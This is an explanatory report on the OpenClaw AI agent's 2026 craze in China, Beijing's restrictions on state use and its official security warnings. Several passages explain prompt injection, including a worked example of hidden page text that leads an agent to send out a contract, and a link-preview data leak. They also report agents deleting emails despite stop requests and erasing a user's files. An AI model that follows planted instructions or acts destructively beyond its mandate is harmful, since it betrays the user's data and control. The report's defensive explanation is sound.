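# OpenClaw and Beijing's Balance Between Promoting and Controlling AI

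## What was OpenClaw, and what did Beijing want from AI agents?

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. An AI agent is software in which an AI model can operate programs, files and accounts to carry out tasks, as well as produce text. If asked to chase an unpaid invoice, an agent can find the invoice, look up the customer's address and send a reminder, whereas a chatbot would only draft one.

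In China the program was nicknamed "lobster", after its mascot, and by early March 2026 it had become a craze. The Star's *China’s OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi’s approach to regulate AI*, a Bloomberg story from that month, described hundreds of people queuing outside a tech shop in Shenzhen for help installing it. The central government had just warned state-run companies and agencies against installing OpenClaw on office computers, while Shenzhen, Wuxi, Hefei and other cities had announced large subsidies for startups that built on it. Both the warning and the subsidies grew out of policies that predate OpenClaw.

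### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's core is a program called the Gateway, which runs continuously on a machine the user controls, such as a laptop or rented server. The Gateway passes information between the user's messaging apps, the machine and an outside AI model, since OpenClaw doesn't contain one. According to OpenClaw's reference guide, the user sets it up by installing the Gateway, choosing a company whose model it will use, entering an access key for that company's service and linking a chat app such as Telegram or WhatsApp. The user can then give it work by text message from anywhere.

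OpenClaw works with many AI models. Its FAQ lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company MiniMax among the suppliers, and users who want to keep their data local can run a model on their own hardware. In late January 2026, OpenClaw's developers added support for two more Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China, so OpenClaw would have been much less useful there if it had supported only their models.

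It also brought business to Chinese model companies. Suppliers generally bill by the token, the unit of text that models process, and an agent uses many tokens because it calls the model at each step of a task. Caixin's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) cites an estimate by Yang Fangxian, founder of the Chinese company 53AI, that two OpenClaw tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 US cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one. One founder's comparison is weak evidence for the size of the gap, but even a much smaller gap would matter to people who run an agent all day.

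The agent's abilities depend on its tools. When the British programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) asked his copy to list them, they included reading and editing files, running commands on the computer, searching the web and controlling a browser. Skills extend these abilities, and each one is a folder with a file of written instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts the agent can run. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, gives examples that include organising files, managing email, trading on financial markets and automating the user's dating. Some skills come with the program, and users can download others from ClawHub, a public registry. OpenClaw's official documentation page, *Skills*, advises users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them before switching them on. Chinese security agencies gave similar advice in March.

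Suppose that a user, away from home, sends a message asking OpenClaw to clear out an overfull inbox. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lays out what follows:

1. The Gateway receives the message and matches it to an ongoing conversation.
2. It assembles a long text for the model. This contains standing instructions, a list of the available skills, background files and the conversation so far, with the new message at the end.
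3. The model answers either with words for the user or with a request to use a tool. Here it would be a command that lists, for example, the latest twenty emails.
4. OpenClaw runs that command on the user's machine, through the user's own email account, and sends the result back to the model.
5. The model's next answer might be a command to archive the newsletters among those twenty. OpenClaw runs it and again returns the result.
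6. The cycle repeats until the model answers in words alone. The user gets those as a chat message, and OpenClaw saves a record of the conversation.

By default, a single run can last up to 48 hours. The sandbox, which would confine the agent's commands to a sealed-off area, is also off by default, so the agent can reach files outside its own folder.

Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, found out in February 2026 how this can go wrong even without an attacker. As Willison relates, Yue had asked OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the conversation outgrew the amount of text the model can take in at once. OpenClaw compressed the earlier part of the conversation, as it does in such cases, and the instruction to wait was lost. The model then issued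 commands that threw out every email older than a certain date that was not on a list to keep. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but they had no effect, and Yue had to run to the computer. This may be because OpenClaw works through one run per conversation at a time, and on some settings a new message is held until the current run ends.

### From weekend project to foundation

Steinberger wrote the first version over a weekend to relay WhatsApp messages. Willison later traced its names through the project's code history. It began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay, and became CLAWDIS in early December and Clawdbot in January. Steinberger had been calling the assistant Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, until the company's legal team "politely asked us to reconsider", in the words of OpenClaw's announcement. The project was therefore renamed Moltbot,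 a reference to lobsters shedding their shells, on 27 January. Steinberger did not like the sound of that name, and it became OpenClaw on 30 January.

By then more than 100,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. By 15 February it had 196,000 stars and about 600 contributors. Stars are bookmarks and measure attention better than use, but few open-source projects have ever drawn so much attention in under three months.

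In mid-February, Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. He wrote on his personal site, steipete, that OpenClaw could become "a huge company" but that he did not want to run one, and that he thought joining OpenAI was the fastest way to bring agents to everyone. OpenClaw would move to a foundation. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a matching promise that the project would stay open source and keep OpenAI's support.

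The foundation did not launch until the summer of 2026. According to OpenClaw's statement, it is an American non-profit with a paid staff, where Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. OpenAI is one of several major donors, and the foundation says donors have no control over the project. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, supplies full-time programmers who work on security, stability and ClawHub. None of this was in place during the Chinese craze in March. OpenClaw was then a foreign program whose creator had just joined an American AI company, and its licence let any firm copy it, alter it and sell the result.

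### What Beijing wanted from agents

In August 2025, three months before the first line of OpenClaw was written, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set targets for the use of AI agents. They appear in the founding document of AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. The "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society development".

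Accounts of this target differ. The Wire China, a news magazine on Chinese business, described it as the share of enterprises with AI agents in their workflows, in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing. The State Council's text does not specify whether the 70 percent refers to people, companies or devices, and it combines agents and devices in a single figure. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the government republished on its English-language site, also combined them. But "terminals" are physical products, which China Daily (2026) explained as covering AI-powered smartphones, connected cars and robots, whereas agents are software. If new phones count, China could come close to 70 percent with few agents like OpenClaw in use. The target is therefore good evidence that Beijing wanted agents to spread fast, but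 it gives little indication of how many it wanted or where.

The State Council called for widespread use of agents in service industries, including software, finance, law, transport and trade. It also wanted them in dangerous workplaces and in jobs that employers struggle to fill. It told officials to support open-source projects and allow for trial and error in new applications. It was more cautious about government offices, saying that AI should enter government affairs "in a safe, steady, and orderly fashion". It added no such qualification for finance, although the March notices later reached the large state banks as well as the ministries.

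Provinces and cities share responsibility for all this. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, but the State Council told every region to fit the programme to local conditions and produce "tangible results", without telling them how. A city government could reasonably conclude that it would earn credit for visible activity around whatever kind of AI was popular.

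Beijing gave agents more prominence in March 2026. On March 5, days before the restrictions became public, Premier Li Qiang presented the government's annual work report to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. According to China Daily, it was the first such report to mention AI agents. Xinhua's summary, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), says the government will promote "faster application" of agents and new devices and encourage large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors. The draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, submitted to the legislature the same day, lists agents among the technologies in which China should innovate, alongside robotics and AI that handles images and sound as well as text. Beijing thus wanted more use of agents now and better Chinese agent technology over the next five years. A foreign open-source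 program could help with the first goal immediately, but its value for the second depended on what Chinese companies built with it.

A growth target lay behind both. In *Report on the Work of the Government*, Li (2026) put the value added of the core digital industries, which include electronics, telecoms and software, at over 10.5 percent of GDP in 2025. The draft plan's target is 12.5 percent by 2030. That would raise the industries' share of GDP by nearly a fifth in five years, and the extra two percentage points equal about 2.8 trillion yuan at the size of the 2025 economy. Li also described an economy with strong supply and weak demand, in which people were finding it harder to get work and earn more.

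The Wire China reported that Beijing hopes agents will raise productivity and fill gaps in the workforce, but they can also replace junior employees. The Star noted that youth unemployment had stayed above 15 percent for six months, and that the human resources ministry had announced in January that it was drafting guidance on AI and jobs. The State Council had foreseen some of this and asked officials to steer investment towards uses of AI that create work. Because the government treats social stability as a security question, unemployment gave it a reason for caution besides hacking and leaks.

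### The means of control

Xi Jinping's "holistic approach to national security" dates from 2014. It extends security beyond defence and policing to fields including the economy, technology, culture and information, and every part of government is supposed to attend to it. The Data Security Law of 2021, which cites Xi's approach as its guiding principle, brought data firmly within the scope of national security. The Star noted that Beijing had already warned about foreign actors seeking Chinese mapping and genetic data. An agent such as OpenClaw on an official's computer can read much of what the official can read, and it sends parts of that to whichever company runs the model. Most countries would leave this to the IT department, but under Xi's approach it is a matter of national security even if nothing has leaked.

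Li invoked the same approach in March and presented it as compatible with growth: "Security is a prerequisite for development, and development provides a guarantee for security." Officials everywhere in China know the formula, but it gives them little help when security and development conflict. The draft plan's two numerical targets for security concern food and energy production, not AI. Officials promoting AI had percentages to meet, while those guarding against its dangers had considerable freedom to decide when the security principle applied.

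They also had a body of rules, though no general AI law like the European Union's. Since 2022 China has regulated one kind of AI at a time:

- Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, make companies register influential algorithms with the authorities and let users switch off personalised recommendations.
- Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media followed in January 2023 and require providers to verify who their users are and to label material that could mislead.
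- From August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to answer for what it produces, and many must pass a security assessment and file their models with the regulator before launch.
- Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry labels. The Star credits China with being the first country to require this.

Regulators can write narrow rules like these quickly and revise them when the technology changes, but a new kind of product may not fit any of them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Bloomberg that AI moves so fast that a regulation "could be out of date before the ink is dry", and thought every government had this problem. The generative AI rules only partly fit OpenClaw. They place duties on companies that provide a service to the public, and someone who downloads a free program and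 runs it at home has no such provider except the company that supplies the model. In March 2026, no Chinese rule settled who is responsible when an agent does something its user did not ask for. The State Council's AI Plus document had called for AI legislation and for risk warning and emergency response systems, but a document specifically on agents did not come until May.

In the meantime, several bodies could claim responsibility for AI agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet and AI services, and wrote most of the rules above, often jointly with other ministries. CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, works under the CAC and publishes warnings about threats and flaws. TC260, a national standards committee, turns broad requirements into technical standards for cybersecurity and AI safety. The Ministry of Industry and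 Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the technology industry, and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI products and helps draft industry standards. In March, CAICT was preparing trials to assess how trustworthy agents like OpenClaw are.

The state-assets regulator, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, acts as the owner of the central government's big non-financial companies and can give their managers instructions that no private firm would receive. The large state banks answer instead to the finance ministry and the financial regulators, while ministries and other agencies take orders from above. Beijing could therefore restrict a program across the whole state sector without first deciding what the law on AI agents should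 be.

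## What was restricted in March 2026, and why was it called a test?

On Wednesday 11 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices over the previous few days warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The text of the notices is not public, so their contents are known only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. They described several different instructions, some much stricter than others.

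### The terms of the notices

ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reproduces Bloomberg's report in full. Later the same day, Reuters published an account based on two sources of its own. Together the two accounts contain six instructions:

| Instruction | Who it applied to | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| A warning not to install OpenClaw on office devices | Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks | Bloomberg's sources in general, and both of Reuters' |
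| A ban on installing it on office computers | Certain employees, including some at state-run banks and government agencies | Some of Bloomberg's sources, and one of Reuters' |
| A ban on installing it on personal phones that use the employer's network | The same employees | Some of Bloomberg's sources; one of Reuters' mentioned personal devices |
| An order to tell superiors about existing installations, for security checks and possible removal | Several of the agencies and enterprises | Some of Bloomberg's sources |
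| A requirement to get approval before using it | Other agencies and enterprises | Bloomberg's sources |
| An extension of the ban to the families of military personnel | Military families | One of Bloomberg's sources |

These terms would have had different effects. A bank clerk under the ban could not use OpenClaw at work. Someone whose employer required approval could request it, and the IT department could then install OpenClaw on a separate machine with no access to customer records. The order to report existing installations suggests that whoever wrote it believed staff had already installed the program. The phone ban, as Bloomberg described it, depended on the company's network, so an employee could presumably still run OpenClaw at home. Only the extension to military families would clearly have affected private life, and the evidence for it is the weakest of the six.

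None of the reports identifies the body that wrote the notices. Bloomberg referred to "Chinese authorities" and Reuters to "regulators". The big state banks and the other central state companies answer to different superiors, so several bodies may have issued their own versions. Or one general instruction may have gone down the hierarchy, with managers at each level deciding how strictly to apply it. The mixture of terms fits either explanation.

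### How strong is the evidence?

Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Reuters could not immediately verify. A later Reuters report cited two sources. One said that regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, who worked at a government agency, said there was no outright ban there, only a warning about the risks and advice not to install the program.

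Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg named its sources, and they may have spoken to some of the same people, so the Reuters report is not quite independent confirmation. It is still good evidence that state bodies were warning their staff against using OpenClaw. Reuters' two sources also differed about how strict the instructions were, much as Bloomberg's did, so it is more likely that the instructions varied than that someone misremembered a single order.

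MIIT and the state-assets regulator did not immediately answer questions from either agency. Their silence on the day of publication is weak evidence, and neither regulator is known to have issued a denial since. The notices are also consistent with what officials said publicly that week. On Monday 9 March, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, posted a long interview about the dangers of AI agents with an IT expert from an institution affiliated with the technology ministry. On Wednesday, the central bank called for a "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" approach to AI in finance, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. A requirement to seek approval would fit that wording better than a complete ban.

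It is much less certain how many state bodies received a notice. Reuters called the extent of the ban unclear and noted that public bodies in Shenzhen were using OpenClaw openly. A research centre under the city's health commission had just run a training session that drew thousands of people. Three days before Bloomberg's story, the state-owned *Southern Daily* reported that the city's Futian district had used OpenClaw to build an agent for civil servants' work.

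Universities responded differently. Peking University's *网信工作动态* (2026), a bulletin that its cybersecurity and IT office issued on 31 March, lists a lecture on OpenClaw and a session for sharing uses of it among that month's activities. NTD's *China's OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* reports that several universities, including Nanjing Institute of Technology, ordered students and staff to uninstall the program from campus systems. NTD is hostile to the Communist Party, but it cites the universities' own notices. Universities are not ministries, and the Peking University events may have come before Bloomberg's report. Even so, the bulletin is hard to reconcile with a uniform ban across all state-run institutions.

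### From mixed instructions to a "ban"

Bloomberg worded its first report carefully. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) avoids the word "ban" in its headline and applies it only to "certain employees" in the full text. ThePrint ran the same text under a summary line that left out "certain". Tom's Hardware used "bans" in its headline but "warned" in its opening sentence. By the end of March, The Wire China reported that regulators had banned employees of state-owned enterprises and government agencies from deploying OpenClaw. It did not mention warnings or prior approval.

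Bloomberg's follow-up of 13 March, which The Star carried, also simplified the events. It described notices that had arrived over several days from unnamed authorities as a warning that "the central government" gave on Wednesday, the day the original story came out. Other outlets conflated the notices with the public security alerts of the same weeks. heise online's *AI bot hype in China* said CNCERT had advised agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, though Bloomberg had not named CNCERT as the author of any notice. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from the privacy association IAPP, gave a milder version, in which regulators' alerts require companies to ban "unprotected use" in finance and other key industries. This implies that protected use may continue.

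The mixture of warnings, approval requirements and bans for some staff was closer to what a cautious employer might do about any new program with access to its files. Yin Tongyue, the chairman of the carmaker Chery, told Bloomberg that he had similarly asked staff not to install OpenClaw until the company could train them. The distinction between these restrictions and a ban throughout the state sector matters for understanding Chinese policy, because such a ban would have directly conflicted with cities' offers of money to startups building on OpenClaw.

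No Chinese authority appears to have confirmed the notices publicly, widened them or lifted them between March and early December 2026. They may no longer be in force, since internal orders can change or lapse without any announcement. The closest thing to a widening was a separate public warning in July about another foreign product, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which Beijing called a security back door, as Constantin (2026) reported in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*.

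### Two versions of the test

Bloomberg's article of 13 March said the OpenClaw craze was testing Beijing's approach to AI, because the government wanted cutting-edge innovation but worried about data security. It said the ambition to spread AI through the economy conflicted with the Communist Party's "instinct for stability and control", which the restrictions reflected. The report of 11 March had gone further and compared OpenClaw to big internet companies such as Alibaba. The Party had reined in those companies after they gathered so much data, and became so much a part of daily life, that it saw them as a threat. The comparison is loose, since OpenClaw had no company behind it in China and did not collect its users' data in one place. It better fits the Chinese firms that sell their own versions.

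Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to threats from new technology with "extraordinary speed", but that people were adopting OpenClaw and similar tools even faster. Matt Sheehan's remark about regulations going out of date before the ink is dry also concerned speed. Neither of them was criticising Beijing for being too strict or too lax.

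The notices are a partial exception to what Schaefer and Sheehan described. They went out within about a month of the craze taking hold, far sooner than any ministry could have drafted a regulation and consulted on it. But the state could move this quickly only because it was instructing its own employees. For the hundreds of millions of other workers in China, Beijing could either publish advice or start the slower process of making rules.

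The Wire China's article of 29 March described a backlash against OpenClaw and a growing number of complaints from "lobster victims". Some said their agents had given personal information or company accounts to strangers, and others had run up large bills by leaving an agent on in the background. A Shanghai consultant surnamed Luo asked QClaw, a Tencent product that lets people use OpenClaw through WeChat, to sort some files into two folders. It permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports for clients.

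The Wire China wrote that Beijing had to protect consumers and prepare them for the risks of agents without holding the technology back. Kristy Loke, a fellow at the research programme MATS who studies Chinese AI governance, said that since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Chinese regulators had often discussed how to balance regulation with the need to stay competitive, and "this is very much a test case of how well that works." Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that promotes AI safety, said that "China's core strategy is diffusion of AI models and applications," by which he meant getting agents into use across the economy, from finance to manufacturing. If that is the core strategy, any rule that discourages ordinary businesses from using agents would be a serious setback for Beijing.

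The two articles are compatible, but they would lead to different verdicts on Beijing's controls. Beijing could protect state data by keeping OpenClaw off officials' computers without making consultants like Luo any safer. It could also set good safety standards for products such as QClaw and still have secrets leak from a ministry where someone had installed the original OpenClaw. The March notices are central to Bloomberg's argument because they concern the state's own information. The Wire China gave them one sentence, after describing the cyberspace authorities' published advice for individuals, companies and cloud providers.

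Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, told The Wire China that new rules might slow development by making people spend more time on compliance. Wang also expected regulation to always lag behind the technology, and so perhaps never be enough. On that view, the rules could slow development without giving Beijing the protection it wanted.

### Jobs and social stability

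Bloomberg also discussed how agents affect jobs and, through jobs, social stability, which The Wire China barely touched. Lu Jianhua, a Tsinghua University professor and a member of China's top political advisory body, told Bloomberg that AI was doing research that had once required a small team. Victor Chen, a fintech worker in Guangzhou who used OpenClaw for projects from mobile games to novels, said governments everywhere were unready for mass unemployment and the unrest it might cause.

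The main evidence was a Peking University study of over a million job postings. It found that recruitment was already falling in the sectors most exposed to AI, including accounting, editing and programming. An occupation is "exposed" if a language model could do much of its work. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?* (Zhang, 2025) ranked accountants, auditors, editors, sales engineers and programmers among the most exposed occupations in China, and cleaners, porters, chefs and dishwashers among the least. The university's National School of Development, where Zhang Dandan is an economist, had also published a report on exposure with the recruitment site Zhaopin. According to Li Shangyi (2025) in China Daily, that report scored editing and translation at 0.89 on its exposure index in 2024, and a group that included human resources, finance and law at 0.68. Job postings declined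 more between 2022 and 2024 in occupations with higher scores.

That correlation makes AI a plausible cause of the decline, but Chinese companies had other reasons to hire fewer office workers in those years, such as the property slump. The figures in the report with Zhaopin also end before OpenClaw existed, and youth unemployment had been above 15 percent for months before the OpenClaw craze. These numbers explain why Beijing would be nervous about agents, but they are not evidence that anyone had yet lost a job to them.

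Later research from Peking University showed a more complicated effect on jobs. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs*, published in June 2026, Zhang said that companies preferred to keep their staff and freeze or reduce outside hiring, so overall unemployment remained stable. This would mainly affect people looking for a first job, so a stable national rate would do little to reassure a government concerned about the young. Another Peking University study found that employers in occupations highly exposed to AI were redesigning jobs and asking for more complex skills. It concluded that this might match people to jobs better, but only in those occupations.

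On 27 January the human resources ministry promised an official document on AI and jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). The government showed little sign of urgency in March. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, said in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that spreading and improving AI appeared to be a higher priority than preventing job losses, and that the government had left itself room to respond later. In June the State Council issued an employment plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan includes creating new AI-related jobs, according to Huang's *China unveils employment-first plan, includes developing new AI-related jobs*. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs* highlights an instruction to monitor how AI creates and destroys jobs.

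The guidance came nine months after the promise. On 10 October Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources, announced an initiative on AI and employment, which *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) called the country's latest effort to adapt its workforce. The General Office of the State Council, which ranks above the ministry, released guidelines on 23 October. Xinhua's *国务院办公厅印发《关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见》* (2026) gives their title, which translates roughly as "Opinions on adapting to the development of AI technology and helping to build an employment-friendly model of development". Xinhua lists 18 tasks, none of which mentions agents by name. One is to set up a mechanism for assessing the risk to employment when organisations adopt AI.

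Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that officials are to favour AI where workers are scarce or conditions dangerous, and to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labour-intensive industries. The guidelines encourage companies to warn affected employees before a large deployment and to help them into new roles. People who lose their jobs should get training, careers advice and full, timely unemployment benefits. The guidelines also call for carrying out AI Plus in depth to create jobs, so they promote AI while trying to cushion its effects.

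The promised guidance did appear, but it may not cover the workers Bloomberg wrote about. Chinese officials generally use "labour-intensive industries" for work such as making clothes or assembling goods, while the falling job postings were for accountants, editors and programmers. Companies are also only encouraged to give notice, not required to. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) does say that new AI-related postings on the recruitment platform Maimai rose nearly 790 percent between January and July, compared with a year earlier. But a rise that steep usually starts from a small number, and editors who cannot find work will not easily become AI engineers.

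### What would count as passing?

Neither Bloomberg nor The Wire China said what Beijing would have to do to pass the test. Employment is a poor measure because no available figures separate the effect of agents from everything else that affected Chinese jobs in 2026. Three narrower questions are easier to check against later events: whether adoption continued outside the state sector, whether the warnings reduced harm, and whether the hurried notices became rules that settle who is responsible for what an agent does.

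Adoption is a fair check because the notices applied to the state sector, while the AI Plus targets cover the whole economy. Private companies may still have read the notices as a sign of Beijing's attitude, especially if they sell to state-owned enterprises, and Reuters could not tell in March whether cities would keep offering their subsidies. The measure of adoption should include agents of all kinds, including Chinese products built on OpenClaw, because a company in Hefei that switches from the original program to Tencent's version does not set back AI Plus. As a rough baseline, official figures reported by Xinhua show that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted some kind of AI by the end of 2025. But growth alone cannot settle the question, because adoption could also grow rapidly if Beijing had lost control.

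Harm is harder to measure because nobody has a reliable count of the files that agents have deleted or the data they have leaked. Complaints tend to rise with the number of users and with press attention, and total harm would fall if people stopped using OpenClaw, even if nobody had become more careful. The useful comparison is harm per user before and after the warnings, or a proxy such as the share of installations that strangers can reach over the internet. Luo's case suggests that advice has limits. The request was harmless, the product came from one of China's largest technology companies, and there is no sign of an attacker. A backup would have saved those reports, but avoiding suspicious downloads would not have.

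The same case is a good test of any rule on responsibility. Luo gave the instruction and the access, Tencent built QClaw on code that OpenClaw's programmers had given away, and a model generated the command that erased the files. In March no Chinese rule specifically settled which of them should bear the loss. The notices did not need to settle it, since an employer can forbid a program without deciding who would be liable for its mistakes. The Wire China reported that one idea under discussion was to give each agent an identity number so that the authorities could trace it to its owner. This would help people harmed by somebody else's agent, but it would do little for Luo, who was both the owner and the victim. To pass this test, Beijing would need to publish a rule that binds private companies and tells a person in Luo's position whom to claim against.

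## What security risks did Chinese officials see?

QClaw could erase Luo's documents because it had the access it needed to sort them. A chatbot that misread the same request would only have given bad advice, which Luo could have ignored. Gabriel Wagner, a part-time researcher at Concordia AI, told The Wire China that "the very features that make OpenClaw so functional also make it potentially dangerous." In March 2026, Chinese officials warned about such accidents, but they wrote more about attacks in which an outsider uses the agent's access against its owner.

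### The lethal trifecta

Five months before the first version of OpenClaw, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explained what makes an agent easy to rob. Willison coined the phrase for a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data, such as email or company files
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- the ability to communicate outward, whether by sending a message or just by loading a web page

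OpenClaw on an ordinary office computer has all three, as the Bloomberg report in ThePrint pointed out.

The combination is dangerous because a language model receives everything, including the user's request, web pages and the contents of files, as one sequence of text. It cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions that appear elsewhere in that text. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injections, another term that Willison coined. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack that hides database commands in ordinary data.

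An employee might ask an office agent to compare the prices on a supplier's web page with those in the company's draft contract. An attacker could have added an instruction to the page for AI assistants to open the draft contract and send its text to a certain web address. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so human visitors will not notice it. When the agent loads the page, the model receives the instruction along with the employee's request. The model may ignore it. If the model follows the instruction, the agent opens the contract, which it has permission to read, and sends the text to the attacker's server. The employee still gets a price comparison and has no reason to suspect anything.

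Removing any one of the three capabilities stops this theft. An agent on a separate machine without contracts has none for an attacker to steal. If the agent reads only documents written by the company's own staff, the attacker's sentence never reaches the model. If it cannot send anything out, it may still open the contract, but the attacker never receives the text. Willison notes that software companies usually fix such leaks by blocking the way data gets out. Nobody has found a way to make models ignore hidden instructions every time.

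Each repair makes the agent less useful, though, because it stops the agent from seeing the user's files, reading incoming mail or sending replies. It is also hard to block every route by which data can leave. In February 2026 PromptArmor, an AI security company, showed that OpenClaw could leak data through link previews in Telegram and Discord (The Hacker News, 2026). Hidden text makes the agent write a link with private data in the address. The messaging app then fetches the page to build a preview, which sends the data to the attacker before the user clicks on anything. Even blocking every route would prevent only theft, since a hidden instruction can make the agent delete files without sending data anywhere.

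OpenClaw connects to the company that runs its model without any attacker's involvement. A Chinese university's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, warned that this company can see any passwords and personal information the agent comes across, and could send back harmful commands for the agent to run.

In a state bank, the private data includes customers' accounts. MIIT's vulnerability database warned that an intrusion through an office agent could spread across the internal network to other systems and databases. CNCERT thought a breach in finance or energy might expose trade secrets or cause "complete paralysis of entire business systems". Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, cited banking professionals who said that internal bank networks already strictly restricted such tools. The March notices may therefore have affected banks' ordinary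 office machines and phones more than their core systems. Some brokerages were less cautious, and their quantitative trading teams were trying OpenClaw for reports and strategy research.

### The official warnings

MIIT's vulnerability database issued the earliest of the main warnings on 5 February, about a month before the queues in Shenzhen. VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, citing Reuters, reports that the ministry had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings. According to CGTN (2026), the database identified relatively high risks under "default or improper configurations", which means that even someone who installed the program and changed nothing was at risk.

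Most of the other warnings came over two weeks in March. On Sunday 8 March, Xinhua introduced OpenClaw to readers of its WeChat account and added a risk warning, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026). In the *People's Daily* interview on Monday, the expert urged caution in sectors from finance to energy but did not give ordinary users a set of rules to follow.

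CNCERT was more specific on Tuesday evening. It called OpenClaw's default security configuration "extremely fragile", in China Daily (2026)'s translation, and noted that the big Chinese cloud platforms all offered to install the program with one click. It named four hazards:

- Hidden instructions in a web page could trick the agent into leaking data or the keys to the user's accounts.
- The agent could misunderstand its user and delete something important.
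- A malicious skill could steal passwords or install other harmful software.
- Attackers could exploit known flaws in OpenClaw's own code to take over the computer.

CNCERT advised users to keep OpenClaw's control port off the internet, run the program in a container (a sealed-off area of the computer) and stop storing passwords and keys as plain text. It also advised them to install security patches promptly, get skills only from trusted sources and turn off automatic updates for those skills. An attacker who takes over a harmless skill can use an automatic update to send malicious code to everyone who has it.

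On Wednesday 11 March, the day of Bloomberg's story, MIIT's database published its most detailed advice, a list of "six dos and six don'ts" drawn up with security firms and companies that provide agents. Users were advised to install the latest official version, give OpenClaw only the access a task requires, approve important actions such as deleting files, and read a skill's code before installing it. They were advised not to use an administrator account, switch off detailed logs or install any skill that asked for a password.

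The database also gave advice for four common uses. It advised companies using OpenClaw in their offices to put it on a separate part of the network and prohibit unapproved copies on internal networks. That prohibition closely resembles the approval requirement in some of the March notices, but the database addressed it to companies in general. It advised programmers to test the agent thoroughly before use and list dangerous commands it may not run, and people using it as a personal assistant to give it access only to the folders it needs. For financial trading, the database warned that an agent could keep placing orders unchecked, and recommended human review and an emergency cut-off. It also named Party and government bodies among the users who could protect themselves with antivirus software, so MIIT evidently did not expect all of them to give up OpenClaw.

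The central bank's call for prudence came the same day, at its annual technology conference. As Tom's Hardware reported it, the call concerned AI in finance generally and was much less detailed than the database's advice on trading.

A warning to factories followed on Thursday from the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an institute under MIIT. Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026) reproduces it in full. The centre feared that an agent on a machine operator's computer might ignore legitimate instructions and issue wrong ones, stopping a production line or damaging equipment. The agent might also misread a request and post confidential production data online. The centre advised companies never to connect OpenClaw directly to an industrial control network, and in principle not to give it system-level access.

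On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security added that many installations were open to the internet, so a stranger could connect without a password. According to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026), the centre also thought the agent's internal permission controls could fail, leading the agent to delete or steal data by itself.

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, released a "safe lobster farming manual" on 17 March. Much of its advice repeated that of the other agencies, including limited access, encryption, isolation and checks of the activity logs. The manual also raised a new risk, harm to people other than the owner. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) notes the ministry's warning that hijacked agents could spread misinformation or commit fraud. The ministry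 exaggerated a little when it said, in Asia Times' translation, that lobsters "lack professional maintenance and patching mechanisms", since CNCERT and MIIT had just told users to install OpenClaw's patches.

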